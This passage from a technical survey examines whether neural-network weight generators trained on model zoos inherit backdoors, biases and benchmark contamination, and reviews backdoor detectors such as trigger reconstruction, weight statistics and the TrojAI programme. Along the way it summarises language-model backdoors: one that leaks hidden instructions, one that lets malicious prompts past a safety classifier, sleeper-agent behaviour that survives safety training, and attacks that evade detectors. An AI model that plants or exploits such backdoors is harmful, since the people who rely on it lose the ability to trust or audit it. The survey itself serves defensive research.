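If one of 16 checkpoints is poisoned, their average contains 6.25 per cent of the backdoor's weight change. If all 16 inherit the change from a poisoned parent, averaging removes none of it. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), a study of merged models, likewise separates the merged change into a clean part and a backdoor part. This calculation applies only to networks with a common base, or at least matching hidden units, because in unrelated networks the weights at the same position in the file can have different roles.

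When averaging reduces the weight change to a sixteenth, the attack's success rate need not fall by the same factor. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. Suppose the trigger adds 8 to the score of the attacker's class in a poisoned network, and the correct class normally leads by 3. If the added score is proportional to the number of poisoned checkpoints in an average of 16, one poisoned checkpoint adds only 0.5 and the answer stays correct. Six would add 3, tying the two classes, and seven would add 3.5 and change the answer. Real networks do not respond so evenly, but the example shows why a backdoor might vanish in one average and work almost every time in another.

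A generator may also weight its sources unequally. In the system built by Biggs and colleagues, each member's share of the output depends on the blend of text the user requests. Users who want a network like the poisoned one would be most at risk, because a request close to the poisoned member's own blend could give that member a share of, say, 0.6, and so keep 60 per cent of b.

Compression could remove a rare change or preserve it. Biggs and colleagues' zoo of 100 models varies in up to 99 directions, and their generator keeps the 50 that account for most of the variation. They found that models trained on different blends had moved away from their common ancestor in nearly perpendicular directions. In a simplified case, each clean model lies at a distance of 1 from the zoo's mean, in its own direction, and one other model has such an offset plus a perpendicular change b. If b has length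 2, that model's distance is √5, or about 2.2, which is far enough from the mean compared with the others that the compression keeps its direction. If b has length 0.1, the distance is 1.005, and whether the direction survives depends on small chance differences among the other models.

Even if compression discards a direction, every decoded network still contains b/100, because decoding starts from the zoo's mean. An offset this small would rarely have any effect. Perplexity on ordinary text would not show whether compression had removed the response to a rare trigger.

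An autoencoder is harder to predict. It is trained to keep the average error over the zoo low, so it could fail to reproduce an oddity in a single checkpoint without raising that average much. But the generators that Zeng and colleagues tested mostly returned copies or simple blends of their training checkpoints, and a close enough copy would include the oddity.

### Dilution measured in merged models

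Experiments on model merging have measured how averaging weights affects a backdoor. Merging combines the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one base model, usually to gain accuracy or combine skills. In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) merged ten versions of an image classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Only one version had a backdoor, so averaging reduced its weight changes to a tenth of their original size.

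| Backdoor in the one poisoned model | Attack success after merging, CIFAR-100 | Attack success after merging, 100 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fixed trigger | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary trigger, strengthened to resist merging | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Trigger fitted to weaknesses in the base model | 27.3% | 84.0% |
| Fitted trigger, strengthened to resist merging | 97.2% | 99.99% |

In all eight cases, accuracy on ordinary images was within 0.1 percentage points of that of a merge of ten clean models. The poisoned model's share was the same in every case, but dilution nearly eliminated the ordinary backdoor and hardly affected the most resistant one, so the m/n formula alone cannot predict whether a backdoor will work.

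The highest figures overstate inheritance, though. Pawlak and colleagues show that the fitted triggers exploit flaws already in the base model and keep working in merges that contain no poisoned model, where ordinary triggers have no effect. The 12.2 and 29.5 per cent in the second row are therefore better evidence that a behaviour passed from one poisoned checkpoint into the average, although both figures varied widely between repetitions.

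Earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether merging models helps remove backdoors. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes merging a backdoored model with several others, on the hypothesis that they will weaken its backdoor signal even if some of them have different backdoors. *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace* (2024) describes how merging can instead spread a backdoor to tasks whose own models were clean, if the backdoor lies in weights that serve many tasks. In that study, attack success on house-number photographs rose significantly after a merge.

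These results carry over best to generators whose output is close to an average of related checkpoints, such as p-diff and Biggs and colleagues' system. Someone who merges models chooses a handful and fixes the proportions, but a generator learns its proportions from hundreds or thousands of checkpoints, so an attacker would know even less about what the poisoned file will be combined with.

### A hypernetwork that passed on a backdoor

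One experiment has shown a backdoor reaching many networks through a system that generates weights. Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022), in *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, simulated federated learning with 100 participants training image classifiers. A central hypernetwork generates a separate classifier for each participant and learns from the updates they send back. The attacker controlled between 1 and 20 participants and tried to make the hypernetwork generate backdoored classifiers for everyone. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

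| Participants controlled by the attacker | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success, new attack | 43.9% | 64.0% | 70.4% | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| Average attack success, poisoned training data only | 10.6% | 17.9% | 29.9% | 41.5% | 50.6% |

The backdoor succeeded 85.9 per cent of the time in the attacker's own classifier. One compromised participant in a hundred was enough to pass on about half that success rate, far more than expected from simple averaging.

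The backdoor spread unevenly. When the server used a defence based on differential privacy, a single compromised participant still produced attack success rates above 40 per cent for 10 legitimate participants on CIFAR-10 and for 22 on a dataset of clothing pictures. A second defence, which discards extreme updates, worked better against few compromised participants than against many. With 15 to 20 compromised participants, attack success remained between 51.7 and 70.6 per cent. This defence's strongest settings also lowered ordinary accuracy from about 80 per cent to between 62 and 68 per cent.

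The attack reduced ordinary accuracy by about 6 percentage points on average. Lai, Phan and colleagues point out that the server would not detect this loss, because it has no clean version of the same system for comparison. The buyer of a generated network generally lacks a clean version too.

The attackers in this study had an advantage over someone who poisons a checkpoint in a zoo. The compromised participants took part throughout training and could respond to whatever the hypernetwork was currently generating, whereas someone who uploads a checkpoint to a hub supplies one fixed file, perhaps years before anyone collects it. The hypernetwork also learned from participants' updates rather than from a collection of finished checkpoints. The experiment shows that a shared source of weights can pass backdoors to people who had no contact with the attacker, but its percentages don't indicate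 what one poisoned file in a zoo would do.

A poisoning test on pFedGPA would come closer to testing whether generated networks inherit a backdoor from a poisoned checkpoint. In this federated system, the server trains a diffusion model on the weights participants upload, much as a weight generator trains on checkpoints from a zoo.

### Backdoors that survive fine-tuning

Many checkpoints on hubs are fine-tuned versions of others, so a backdoor that survives fine-tuning can enter a model zoo through fine-tuned copies whose makers don't know about it. Generated networks may also be fine-tuned. Falk and colleagues' larger networks perform at or near chance until they are trained further, and any inherited backdoor would have to survive that training.

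Ordinary backdoors often do not survive fine-tuning. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored language models on programming and mathematics problems, which were unlike the data used to plant the backdoors. The persistence of two standard backdoors fell below 30 per cent in every model, and often to zero in the larger ones, while that of a backdoor designed to last stayed at 99 to 100 per cent.

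Even the durable backdoors weakened when the researchers fine-tuned a whole 1.5-billion-weight model without any data from the original task. Accuracy on that task fell to 81 per cent and attack success fell to 67 per cent. The near-perfect figures seem to depend partly on training that preserves the model's old skills, and most users want fine-tuning to preserve them.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Supply Chain Poisoning*, report a similar contrast for pretrained models that others adapt to their own tasks. They say that fine-tuning easily erases earlier backdoors of this type, but their own attack achieved nearly 100 per cent success on most of six tasks, although the attacker had no access to the fine-tuning data.

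Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning can also depend on the network and the data. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) fine-tuned the affected layers of three kinds of image classifier with 20 passes through a few hundred clean pictures. The table gives attack success before and after fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
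| CIFAR-10 | Above 99% throughout | 93.5% → 40.3% | Above 99% throughout |
| House numbers | 75.5% → 71.1% | Fell to 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| Road signs | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The backdoor in the same small convolutional network survived almost perfectly on one dataset and nearly disappeared on another, so a user who fine-tunes a generated network cannot assume they know whether a backdoor will remain.

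Results for language models are also mixed. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) tested a backdoor that makes a model reveal its hidden instructions when the input reaches a certain length. The backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after the model was fine-tuned on the unrelated task of sorting news articles. According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) found that a backdoor for inserting security flaws into code remained active through reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless.

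All these experiments begin with the complete poisoned weights. A weight generator would first have to reproduce those weights, so the survival rates apply directly only to an accurate copy. They are weaker evidence about a large generated network whose accuracy starts at chance. Falk and colleagues attribute that poor start to small impurities in the generated weights, which a few training steps can generally correct. On clean data, those steps correct errors on ordinary examples. Clean data contain no triggered inputs, so the steps do not directly train the network to restore a damaged backdoor or to remove one that decoding left intact.

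### What ordinary tests and selection would miss

The fourth premise has the strongest support, because an attacker designs a backdoor to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. If a trigger occurs by chance in one input per million, a test on 10,000 inputs would have about a 1 per cent chance of including it, and the resulting error would lower measured accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

Fine-tuning can restore most of the accuracy a network loses to a backdoor attack without removing the backdoor. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, the attack lowered the small convolutional network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 74.1 per cent, compared with 80.2 per cent for a clean one. One pass of fine-tuning raised it to 79.1 per cent, and the backdoor still worked more than 99 per cent of the time. The backdoored news-sorting model in *MetaBackdoor* was 91.55 per cent accurate, compared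 with 91.68 per cent for one fine-tuned from a clean start.

Zoo builders often keep only high-performing checkpoints, and users may generate many networks and choose the best. Selecting for performance would catch some attacks. A builder who knew what accuracy to expect might exclude a checkpoint whose accuracy had dropped from 80.2 to 74.1 per cent. But selection would miss the backdoors in Pawlak and colleagues' study, because adding them to a clean model left its accuracy stable. It could even help an attacker who uploads an unusually accurate checkpoint.

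A checkpoint whose weights are close to those of a clean one can still contain a backdoor. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?*, Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) produced backdoors with very small average changes to the weights. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) report successful backdoors that altered six parameters of a digit classifier or 0.02 per cent of a language model's weights.

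### The missing experiment

Wang and colleagues warn that generators can inherit backdoors, but this is a prediction, because no published study appears to have trained a weight generator on a deliberately poisoned model zoo and then looked for the backdoor in its output. The prediction is close to certain when the generator exactly replicates a poisoned checkpoint, or when all the models in the zoo descend from a poisoned parent and still have its backdoor. It is much more speculative when the zoo contains a single poisoned file among thousands of unrelated ones.

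The generators that most clearly copy their training networks are also poorly suited to an attack. HyperDiffusion's networks, for example, only encode aeroplane shapes, so a trigger could have little effect. Generators that produce more useful networks tend to rely on adapters, fine-tuning or a model zoo made in the laboratory. When a generator learns from one architecture and produces another, as Falk and colleagues' can, the poisoned weights may have no counterpart in the output.

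A generator that learns general patterns would probably treat a backdoor in one checkpoint as noise, but might reproduce one that many checkpoints share. To test this, researchers would need to vary how many checkpoints carry the backdoor and whether those checkpoints have a common parent. They would also need to report results for the worst individual networks as well as the average, because a few complete copies of a poisoned checkpoint would barely change the average. If a generator copied uniformly at random from 2,749 checkpoints and only one was poisoned, testers would have to generate about 8,200 networks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the backdoor at least once.

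## Inherited biases and contamination

A generated network can also behave badly without an attack. A bias here is any systematic tendency that a network acquired from its training data or training method. The generator passes on a bias if the networks it generates have it because the checkpoints in the zoo did.

The effects of contamination depend on which checkpoints are in the zoo. Defective checkpoints can lower the quality of generated networks. If checkpoints were trained on a benchmark later used to evaluate them, the results are inflated. Generated checkpoints that end up back in a zoo pass one generator's errors on to the next.

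### How strongly training text marks the weights

The best evidence that data properties pass through a weight generator comes from the GPT-2 zoo, whose members differ in the blend of text used in their last stage of training. Biggs and colleagues first measured how much of the blend is visible in the real weights. They used the 20 models trained on a single kind of text, four for each of five kinds. Let SS_B be the part of the models' total squared distance from the overall average that comes from differences between the five group averages, and SS_W the part that comes from differences within groups. The simple ratio SS_B/(SS_B + SS_W) is slightly too high, because even groups drawn at random have different averages. The corrected share is

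σ²/(σ² + MS_W), with MS_W = SS_W/15 and σ² = (SS_B − 4·MS_W)/20

It comes to 92, 90 and 82 per cent from the smallest model size to the largest.

These figures are an upper bound, because the 20 models have the most extreme blends in the zoo. An ordinary blend leaves a much weaker trace in the weights than an all-French one. For the 80 mixed blends, the team predicted each model's weights with a quadratic formula fitted to the other blends, and the formula captured only 22 to 34 per cent of the variance.

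The generator picks up the mark. A flow-matching model can be run backwards, from a network's code to noise, which gives the exact likelihood of that code under any requested blend. The team did this for real models held back from the generator's training and checked which of the 85 blends made each one most likely. This identified the correct blend for 94 to 97 per cent of the models, compared with 1.2 per cent for guessing. Some of this success may come from elimination, since the generator had been trained on models with the other blends.

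Generated models respond less to the blend than real ones do. For each kind of text, the team fitted a line relating a model's log perplexity to that text's share of the blend. The table gives the slope for generated models as a percentage of the slope for real ones.

| Kind of text | 51 million weights | 124 million weights | 355 million weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 68% | 58% | 57% |
| Code | 63% | 57% | 54% |
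| Mathematics | 62% | 54% | 48% |
| Web text | 52% | 47% | 40% |
| Books | 23% | 15% | 12% |
| Average | 54% | 46% | 42% |

At the smallest size, for example, raising French's share of the blend by 50 percentage points lowers perplexity on French by about 41 per cent in real models and 30 per cent in generated ones. The effect of books almost disappears, which Biggs and colleagues suggest may be because books overlap with the other kinds of text.

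A generator's weak response to requests offers less protection than it might seem to, because if generated models are pulled towards the zoo's average, a user who wants less of something gets more of it than requested. Suppose objectionable text makes up 20 per cent of the average blend and a user requests a model without any. A generator that moves only halfway from the average to the request would supply a model that behaves as if the share were 10 per cent. No request would remove a tendency inherited from the common ancestor.

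### From kinds of text to social and factual biases

Social and factual biases also come largely from training data, so they plausibly pass through a generator in the same way. If training on more of some kind of text makes models more prejudiced, models generated for a data mix with more of that text should be more prejudiced too, though perhaps to a lesser degree.

The GPT-2 results do not establish this. Whether a model was trained on French or on computer code is about as large a difference in training data as one could choose, and it has the largest effect on the weights. The five directions in which the zoo varies most hold 84 per cent of its variance. The blend predicts 95 per cent of the variation in those five directions, but almost none beyond the first 25. A prejudice that depends on a small change to the weights might lie in a direction that the generator reproduces badly or the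 compression discards.

These models are also too weak for a test of factual bias. Biggs and colleagues tried MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test covering many subjects, on 435 models. All scored within five questions of 24.2 per cent, because they preferred the same answer letter on every question. A fair test would need more capable models and a bias that researchers could vary, for instance by changing how often "she" refers to an engineer in the training text. They could then compare the effect in real and generated models.

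Inherited bias is a greater risk in public collections because many of their models share training data. About half of the vision models that Falk and colleagues downloaded appear to have been trained on versions of ImageNet. If ImageNet under-represents some group of people, a large share of the collection could have a similar skew, and combining more checkpoints trained on the same data would not average it out.

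### Defective files in public registries

Nobody seems to have measured how many checkpoints in a downloaded model zoo are defective. The closest evidence concerns quantised language models, whose weights have been rounded to a few bits each so that the models fit on ordinary computers. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) tested the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running such models. From 15 model lines, the audit included all 305 files that could follow instructions and write code, had a labelled precision and were no larger than 8 gigabytes. Of these, 291 were quantised.

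Patodiya tested each file on 15 easy Python tasks and flagged it as suspect if it solved at most two while higher-precision versions of the same model typically solved at least eight. He then tested the suspect files on all 164 tasks of a standard programming benchmark and classified those that solved fewer than 10 per cent as non-functional.

Seven of the 305 files failed (2.3 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 4.7), and six of them solved no tasks. The failed files came from three of the 35 model variants (8.6 per cent), and all were among the 48 files that stored a small model at two or three bits per weight. The count is a lower bound because the rule requires a working high-precision version for comparison. Full tests found eight more files that solved fewer than 10 per cent of the tasks, but seven of these were versions of one model that does badly at every precision.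 All 66 files sampled from those that passed the screen were functional.

The usual conversion method, not file corruption, had ruined the failed models. Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the original weights, and every stored number matched. For one of the models, adding a calibration step, which uses sample text to decide which rounding errors matter most, raised the score from zero to between 76 and 113 tasks at three of the four precisions that had failed. The same method without calibration did not break a smaller model from the same family. A zoo builder therefore has to run a model to detect such failures, because checking a file's origin and conversion method won't reveal them.

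Running a checkpoint can also give misleading results. Patodiya tested 22 popular files from Hugging Face, and two did poorly because they lacked the template that formats a user's request. With the right template, they solved 98 and 101 tasks, up from 16 and 18. Their weights were sound, so a builder who rejected them would have lost two good training examples.

All seven failed files load and produce text at normal speed, so they would probably pass basic checks like those of Falk and colleagues. At a rate of 2.3 per cent, 2,000 downloads would include 46 defective ones. But the audit covered code-writing language models in a curated library, while Falk and colleagues collected vision models that anyone could have uploaded, so the real number could be much higher or lower.

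It is also unclear how much a few dozen defective checkpoints would harm a generator. *Diffusing to the Top* (2024), which generates networks for graph data, compared a zoo of all but the first ten checkpoints from a training run with a zoo made by briefly training the best checkpoint further. The first zoo led to noticeably worse networks. But half-trained checkpoints are not quite the same as defective ones, and the first zoo's greater variety may also have made it harder to learn.

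Falk and colleagues expected a large enough collection to compensate for noisy downloads. Their good results fit that view, but they didn't retrain without the defective checkpoints, so they can't say how much the noise affected performance. When they generated classifiers, a zoo with the full mixture of architectures did better than one of vision transformers alone on two of three datasets. On CIFAR-100 it did worse, with 26 per cent accuracy against 32 per cent.

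### Benchmark leakage through checkpoint selection

A generator that has never processed a test image can still benefit from test-set leakage if somebody used test scores to choose its training checkpoints. Suppose that 100 classifiers would each get 75 per cent of all possible images right. On a test of n images, luck moves a classifier's score by a typical amount of

√(0.75 × 0.25/n)

which is 1.4 percentage points for 1,000 images. If the classifiers' luck is independent, the ten with the highest scores will average about 77.4 per cent. They are no better than the other 90, and on new images they would average 75.

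If a generator trained on those ten classifiers copies them, its networks will make the same lucky guesses and score about 77.4 per cent on the same test. If it produces new solutions of equal quality, its networks will score about 75 per cent, because they won't systematically repeat those guesses. This kind of leakage therefore makes a generator that memorises look better than one that generalises. The advantage shrinks to about 0.8 percentage points with 10,000 test images, and shrinks further if the classifiers resemble one another. Checkpoints trained directly on the test images could inflate the score much more, because copies would also reproduce memorised answers.

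Selecting among generated networks by test score has a similar effect, though it seems to matter little when the networks are nearly alike. *Recurrent Diffusion for Large-Scale Parameter Generation* (2025), the paper on RPG, reports the best, average and worst accuracy, so readers can judge the effect of selection. For one network, these were 75.0, 74.8 and 74.6 per cent. *Diffusing to the Top* avoids the problem by selecting networks on separate validation data and then reporting the chosen network's test accuracy.

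Selection matters more when generated networks vary widely. *Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) uses SANE to generate many networks and keeps the best by a chosen performance measure. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, this raised average accuracy from 64.8 to 68.1 per cent. Much of the gain is probably real, because the generated networks differ in quality, but any part that came from selecting networks on the test images would disappear on new images.

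Test scores can also contaminate generated weights if the generator is conditioned on them. Peebles and colleagues train G.pt with each checkpoint's recorded loss or error as a condition, then request networks with a low value. If a similar system used errors measured on the test set, requesting a low error would mean requesting weights that suit the test images in particular.

The text collections used by Biggs and colleagues contain exact duplicates of some documents, often close together. Splitting a collection by position could therefore have put one copy in the training data and another in the test data. To prevent this, the researchers assigned each document by a code computed from its text, so identical documents always went into the same set. Near-duplicates could still have been separated, because changing one character changes the code.

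Anyone who downloads a zoo has to rely on what the original developers did. Wang and colleagues recommend filtering or grouping the zoo by each checkpoint's data and training recipe. However, training data are often undocumented on hubs, and builders then cannot use this method to exclude models trained on a given benchmark.

### Training on generated weights

Once people upload generated networks to hubs, the next model zoo may include them. This is a concern because of work on model collapse, in which generative models of text or images lose variety or drift from real data as they train on one another's output. No one appears to have published an experiment testing what happens when a weight generator is trained on generated weights for several rounds.

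A simple calculation shows the mechanism. Suppose each round estimates some average property of real data from n fresh real examples, given weight w, and n examples generated by the previous round's model, given weight 1 − w. Let v be the error variance from sampling n examples. The error variance V carried from one round to the next then becomes

V_new = w²v + (1 − w)²(V_old + v)

With no real data, w is 0 and the variance grows by v every round without limit. This is the random walk described in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), and its steps are smaller when each round uses more examples. With fresh real data, the variance converges, and its limit is lowest when w² + w = 1, or w ≈ 0.62. That number is the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which also appears in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025). In that paper, weighting real and generated data well did much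 better than pooling them.

The calculation should apply to sampling error in weights as much as in images. Weight zoos may be more exposed to this error, because many hold hundreds or thousands of examples, while image collections hold millions. Real generators also add their own errors. At the two smaller sizes of the GPT-2 zoo, generated codes for a single blend are only about 70 per cent as spread out as those of real models. If every round of retraining on generated models alone narrowed the spread by the same factor, about 17 per cent of the original spread would remain after five rounds. Nobody has checked whether the factor would stay the same.

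The closest experiment on weights reused generated networks without retraining the generator. Schürholt and colleagues took the best networks from one round of SANE's sampling, used their codes as starting points for the next, and repeated this. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 68.1 to 68.6 per cent. After ten rounds of ordinary training on real images, networks sampled with and without this repetition were equally accurate. Keeping only the networks that performed well in each round gave the process outside information that the theory's worst case lacks.

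RPG's developers tried a different kind of feedback, in which the system generates a network piece by piece and takes each piece as input for the next. This method failed to produce working networks, which they attribute to accumulating noise. The failure occurred while generating a single network, so it is weak evidence about retraining.

Unlike people who collect text or images from the web, zoo builders can test a generated network on real data and discard it if it performs badly. People will also fine-tune many generated networks before uploading them, which adds new information. Falk and colleagues' larger generated networks need fine-tuning to work at all. Neither safeguard is designed to preserve variety. If the most accurate networks resemble one another, keeping only those could reduce the zoo's variety faster, and testing for accuracy would not remove a bias that doesn't reduce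 accuracy.

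## Auditing checkpoints and generated networks for backdoors

An accuracy test can expose a broken checkpoint, but a well-made backdoor leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so an auditor has to look for the backdoor itself. This can be done by searching for inputs that activate it or by examining the weights for traces of it. The auditor can check the checkpoints in the zoo before the weight generator is trained on them, and then check each network it generates.

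### Before training or after generation

A zoo builder has to audit each checkpoint only once, and removing a poisoned one protects everyone who later uses the generator. The builder can also examine the backdoor at full strength, before the generator blends the checkpoint with others, and may have the checkpoint's parent model for comparison. But an audit of the zoo cannot catch a backdoor an attacker has put in the generator. It also does not show whether a missed backdoor will reach the generated networks.

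Auditing the generated networks covers both cases, because it tests the networks that people will use. The audit has to include every network, though, because a small sample would probably miss a rare copy of a poisoned checkpoint. Even a full audit might miss a backdoor that blending has weakened, because many detectors look for a trigger that works almost every time. A trigger that works 30 per cent of the time might not stand out from the accidental weaknesses of a clean network.

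### Reconstructing a trigger from behaviour

If a classifier has a working backdoor, some small change to the input sends almost every image to the attacker's chosen class. Trigger reconstruction, often called trigger inversion, is a search for that change. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025), in *DeBackdoor*, do this without access to the weights:

1. Create a random trigger, such as a small patch of coloured pixels, add it to a few clean images, and measure how strongly it pushes the classifier towards the suspected class.
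2. Alter the trigger slightly, by changing a pixel, its shape or its position, and measure again.
3. Keep the altered trigger if it works better. If it works worse, keep it anyway with a probability that starts near 1 and falls towards 0, so that the search does not get stuck early on a mediocre trigger.
4. After a set number of rounds, report a backdoor if the final trigger changes the answer for nearly every image.

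The measurement is a smoothed version of the attack success rate. The ordinary rate would guide the search poorly because a slight improvement in the trigger rarely changes any of the classifier's answers.

Someone with a single generated network, a few test images and no access to the zoo could run this search. They would have to guess the kind of trigger, such as a patch, a colour filter or an image warp, because each kind needs its own search. Popovic and colleagues report almost perfect detection for the kinds they tried.

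Many methods of this type are slow because they repeat the search for every class the attacker might have chosen. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse, one of the best known, needs more than eight days for a classifier with 250 classes. At that speed, one machine would need more than 40 years to audit 2,000 such classifiers.

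### Probing with random inputs and prefixes

Yu and colleagues avoid the search. An image classifier consists of a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into a score for each class. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the region of feature space that the head assigns to the attacker's target class, so the head assigns random features to that class more often than it would without the backdoor.

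The HTell system first passes a few images of random noise through the backbone to find the range of values the head receives. If the features are never negative, it draws random features uniformly between 0 and 1. If they can be negative, it draws from a normal distribution centred on zero and wide enough to cover the observed range. It then feeds these features directly to the head and checks whether one class gets an unusually strong response.

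HTell detected 99.03 per cent of backdoored image classifiers and wrongly flagged 2.11 per cent of clean ones in a test on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, covering 21 kinds of attack. It took 12.69 milliseconds per model, or about 25 seconds for 2,000 models.

Auditors probe language models with text because these models have no short list of classes to check. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* tests adapters that label prompts as malicious or harmless, with a backdoor that makes malicious prompts pass as harmless. The auditor puts a variety of prefixes in front of malicious prompts and records how often each prefix leads the adapter to label them harmless. The auditor then computes two statistics, the average rate over all prefixes and a measure of how far the most effective prefix stands out from the rest.

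Together, the two statistics correctly classified all 34 adapters as poisoned or clean when some prefixes shared words with the trigger. When no prefixes did, they caught 83 to 87 per cent of the poisoned adapters with no false alarms. The thresholds were set on a 1.5-billion-weight model, and they also worked on a 7-billion-weight model of the same family and a smaller one from another family.

The choice of prefixes matters because a backdoor may respond only to particular words. One adapter was poisoned using a citation of a numbered internet standard (an RFC) as the trigger. It let through 96 per cent of malicious prompts that began with any RFC citation, but only 17 per cent of those that began with similar citations from other organisations. With a different trigger, the statistic based on the most effective prefix failed completely when no prefix resembled the trigger.

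### Reading the weights

Weight-based detectors don't run the suspect model, so they need no guesses about its trigger. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, examine the four matrices that an adapter adds to one attention layer. They use the singular values of each matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, which measure how strongly it acts in each of r separate directions. Two of their statistics are

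E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pᵣ log pᵣ), where pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

E is the largest singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values, and the entropy H is high when the directions are equally strong. A matrix with singular values 2, 2, 2 and 2 has E = 0.25 and H = 1.39, while one with 5, 1, 1 and 1 has E = 0.63 and H = 1.07. The second matrix is more suspicious because a simple rule linking a trigger to a response may need only one strong direction. The other three statistics are the largest singular value σ₁, the matrix's overall magnitude, and a measure of how many extreme entries it has.

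This gives 20 numbers per adapter, which a logistic regression combines into a probability that the adapter is poisoned. For each of three base models, the team fitted the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 of each, and it made no mistakes. However, the poisoned test adapters had the same two triggers as the ones used for fitting, and no attacker tried to evade the detector. With only 50 clean adapters in each test, the true false-alarm rate could also still be almost 6 per cent.

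Weight statistics can depend heavily on the base model and the adapter's settings. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, the statistic that best detected poisoned adapters on the 1.5-billion-weight model had an AUC of 1.00. On the 7-billion-weight model its AUC fell to 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5), because the random starting weights affected it more than the poisoning did. A threshold set for adapters of rank 16 caught no poisoned adapters of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32.

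*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method for recovering part of a backdoor's trigger from a fine-tuned model's weights. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. These raw scores are almost useless because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tuned models, and reports the token whose score is the most standard deviations above its average in those models.

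For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, this token was part of the trigger phrase. An auditor can then try phrases containing it and see whether the model misbehaves. But two kinds of attacker who knew the method defeated it in Khilar's tests, one without losing any attack success or ordinary accuracy.

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can give some networks a backdoor that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal. These proofs do not cover attackers who can only fine-tune on poisoned data, and Khilar cites an argument that auditors can always reconstruct the triggers of backdoors planted that way.

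### Results of the TrojAI programme

The largest test of detectors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes 19,264 models built for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware detectors to language models with 9 billion weights. In each round, research teams developed detectors on labelled models and submitted them to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on models the teams had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet.

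The table gives the best AUC that the final report lists for each approach in eight of the later rounds. The right-hand column uses the report's grouping, which includes some methods that examine a model's responses without reconstructing a trigger.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors, 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
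| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Navigation agents, fixed settings, 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigation agents, randomised settings, 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-traffic malware detectors, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Language models, 2024 | None listed | 1.00 |

The two object-detection rounds show that weight analysis depends heavily on the models being uniform. Its AUC fell from 0.96 in 2022, when the models had two architectures and one dataset, to 0.75 in 2023, when they were more varied. Detectors from the early image rounds also tended to do worse on models from other rounds, although one group's detectors became more general over time. A model zoo downloaded from a public hub would be more varied than any of these rounds.

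The perfect score for language models comes from a test set of only 12 models. One of the two winning systems, BAIT, searches for the attacker's intended response instead of the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the first word of a response and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty, as it would if it had learned a fixed sentence. On 125 language models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for adapted versions of five existing search methods. BAIT would be less suited to a backdoor that changes the model's general behaviour without producing a fixed text. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract topic or the context of a conversation.

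Permutation symmetry also interfered with weight analysis. When classifiers were trained from different random starts, sorting their weights before analysis raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for a handwritten-digit network and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a road-sign network. For classifiers fine-tuned from pretrained models, whose units were already in matching positions, sorting lowered the AUC, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80.

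False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. Clean models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can sometimes exploit these much as they would a planted trigger. Patches that exploit accidental weaknesses in object detectors can succeed more than half the time. A backdoor detector that flags such a weakness has found a real flaw, but the flaw is not evidence of sabotage.

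### What an alarm means when backdoors are rare

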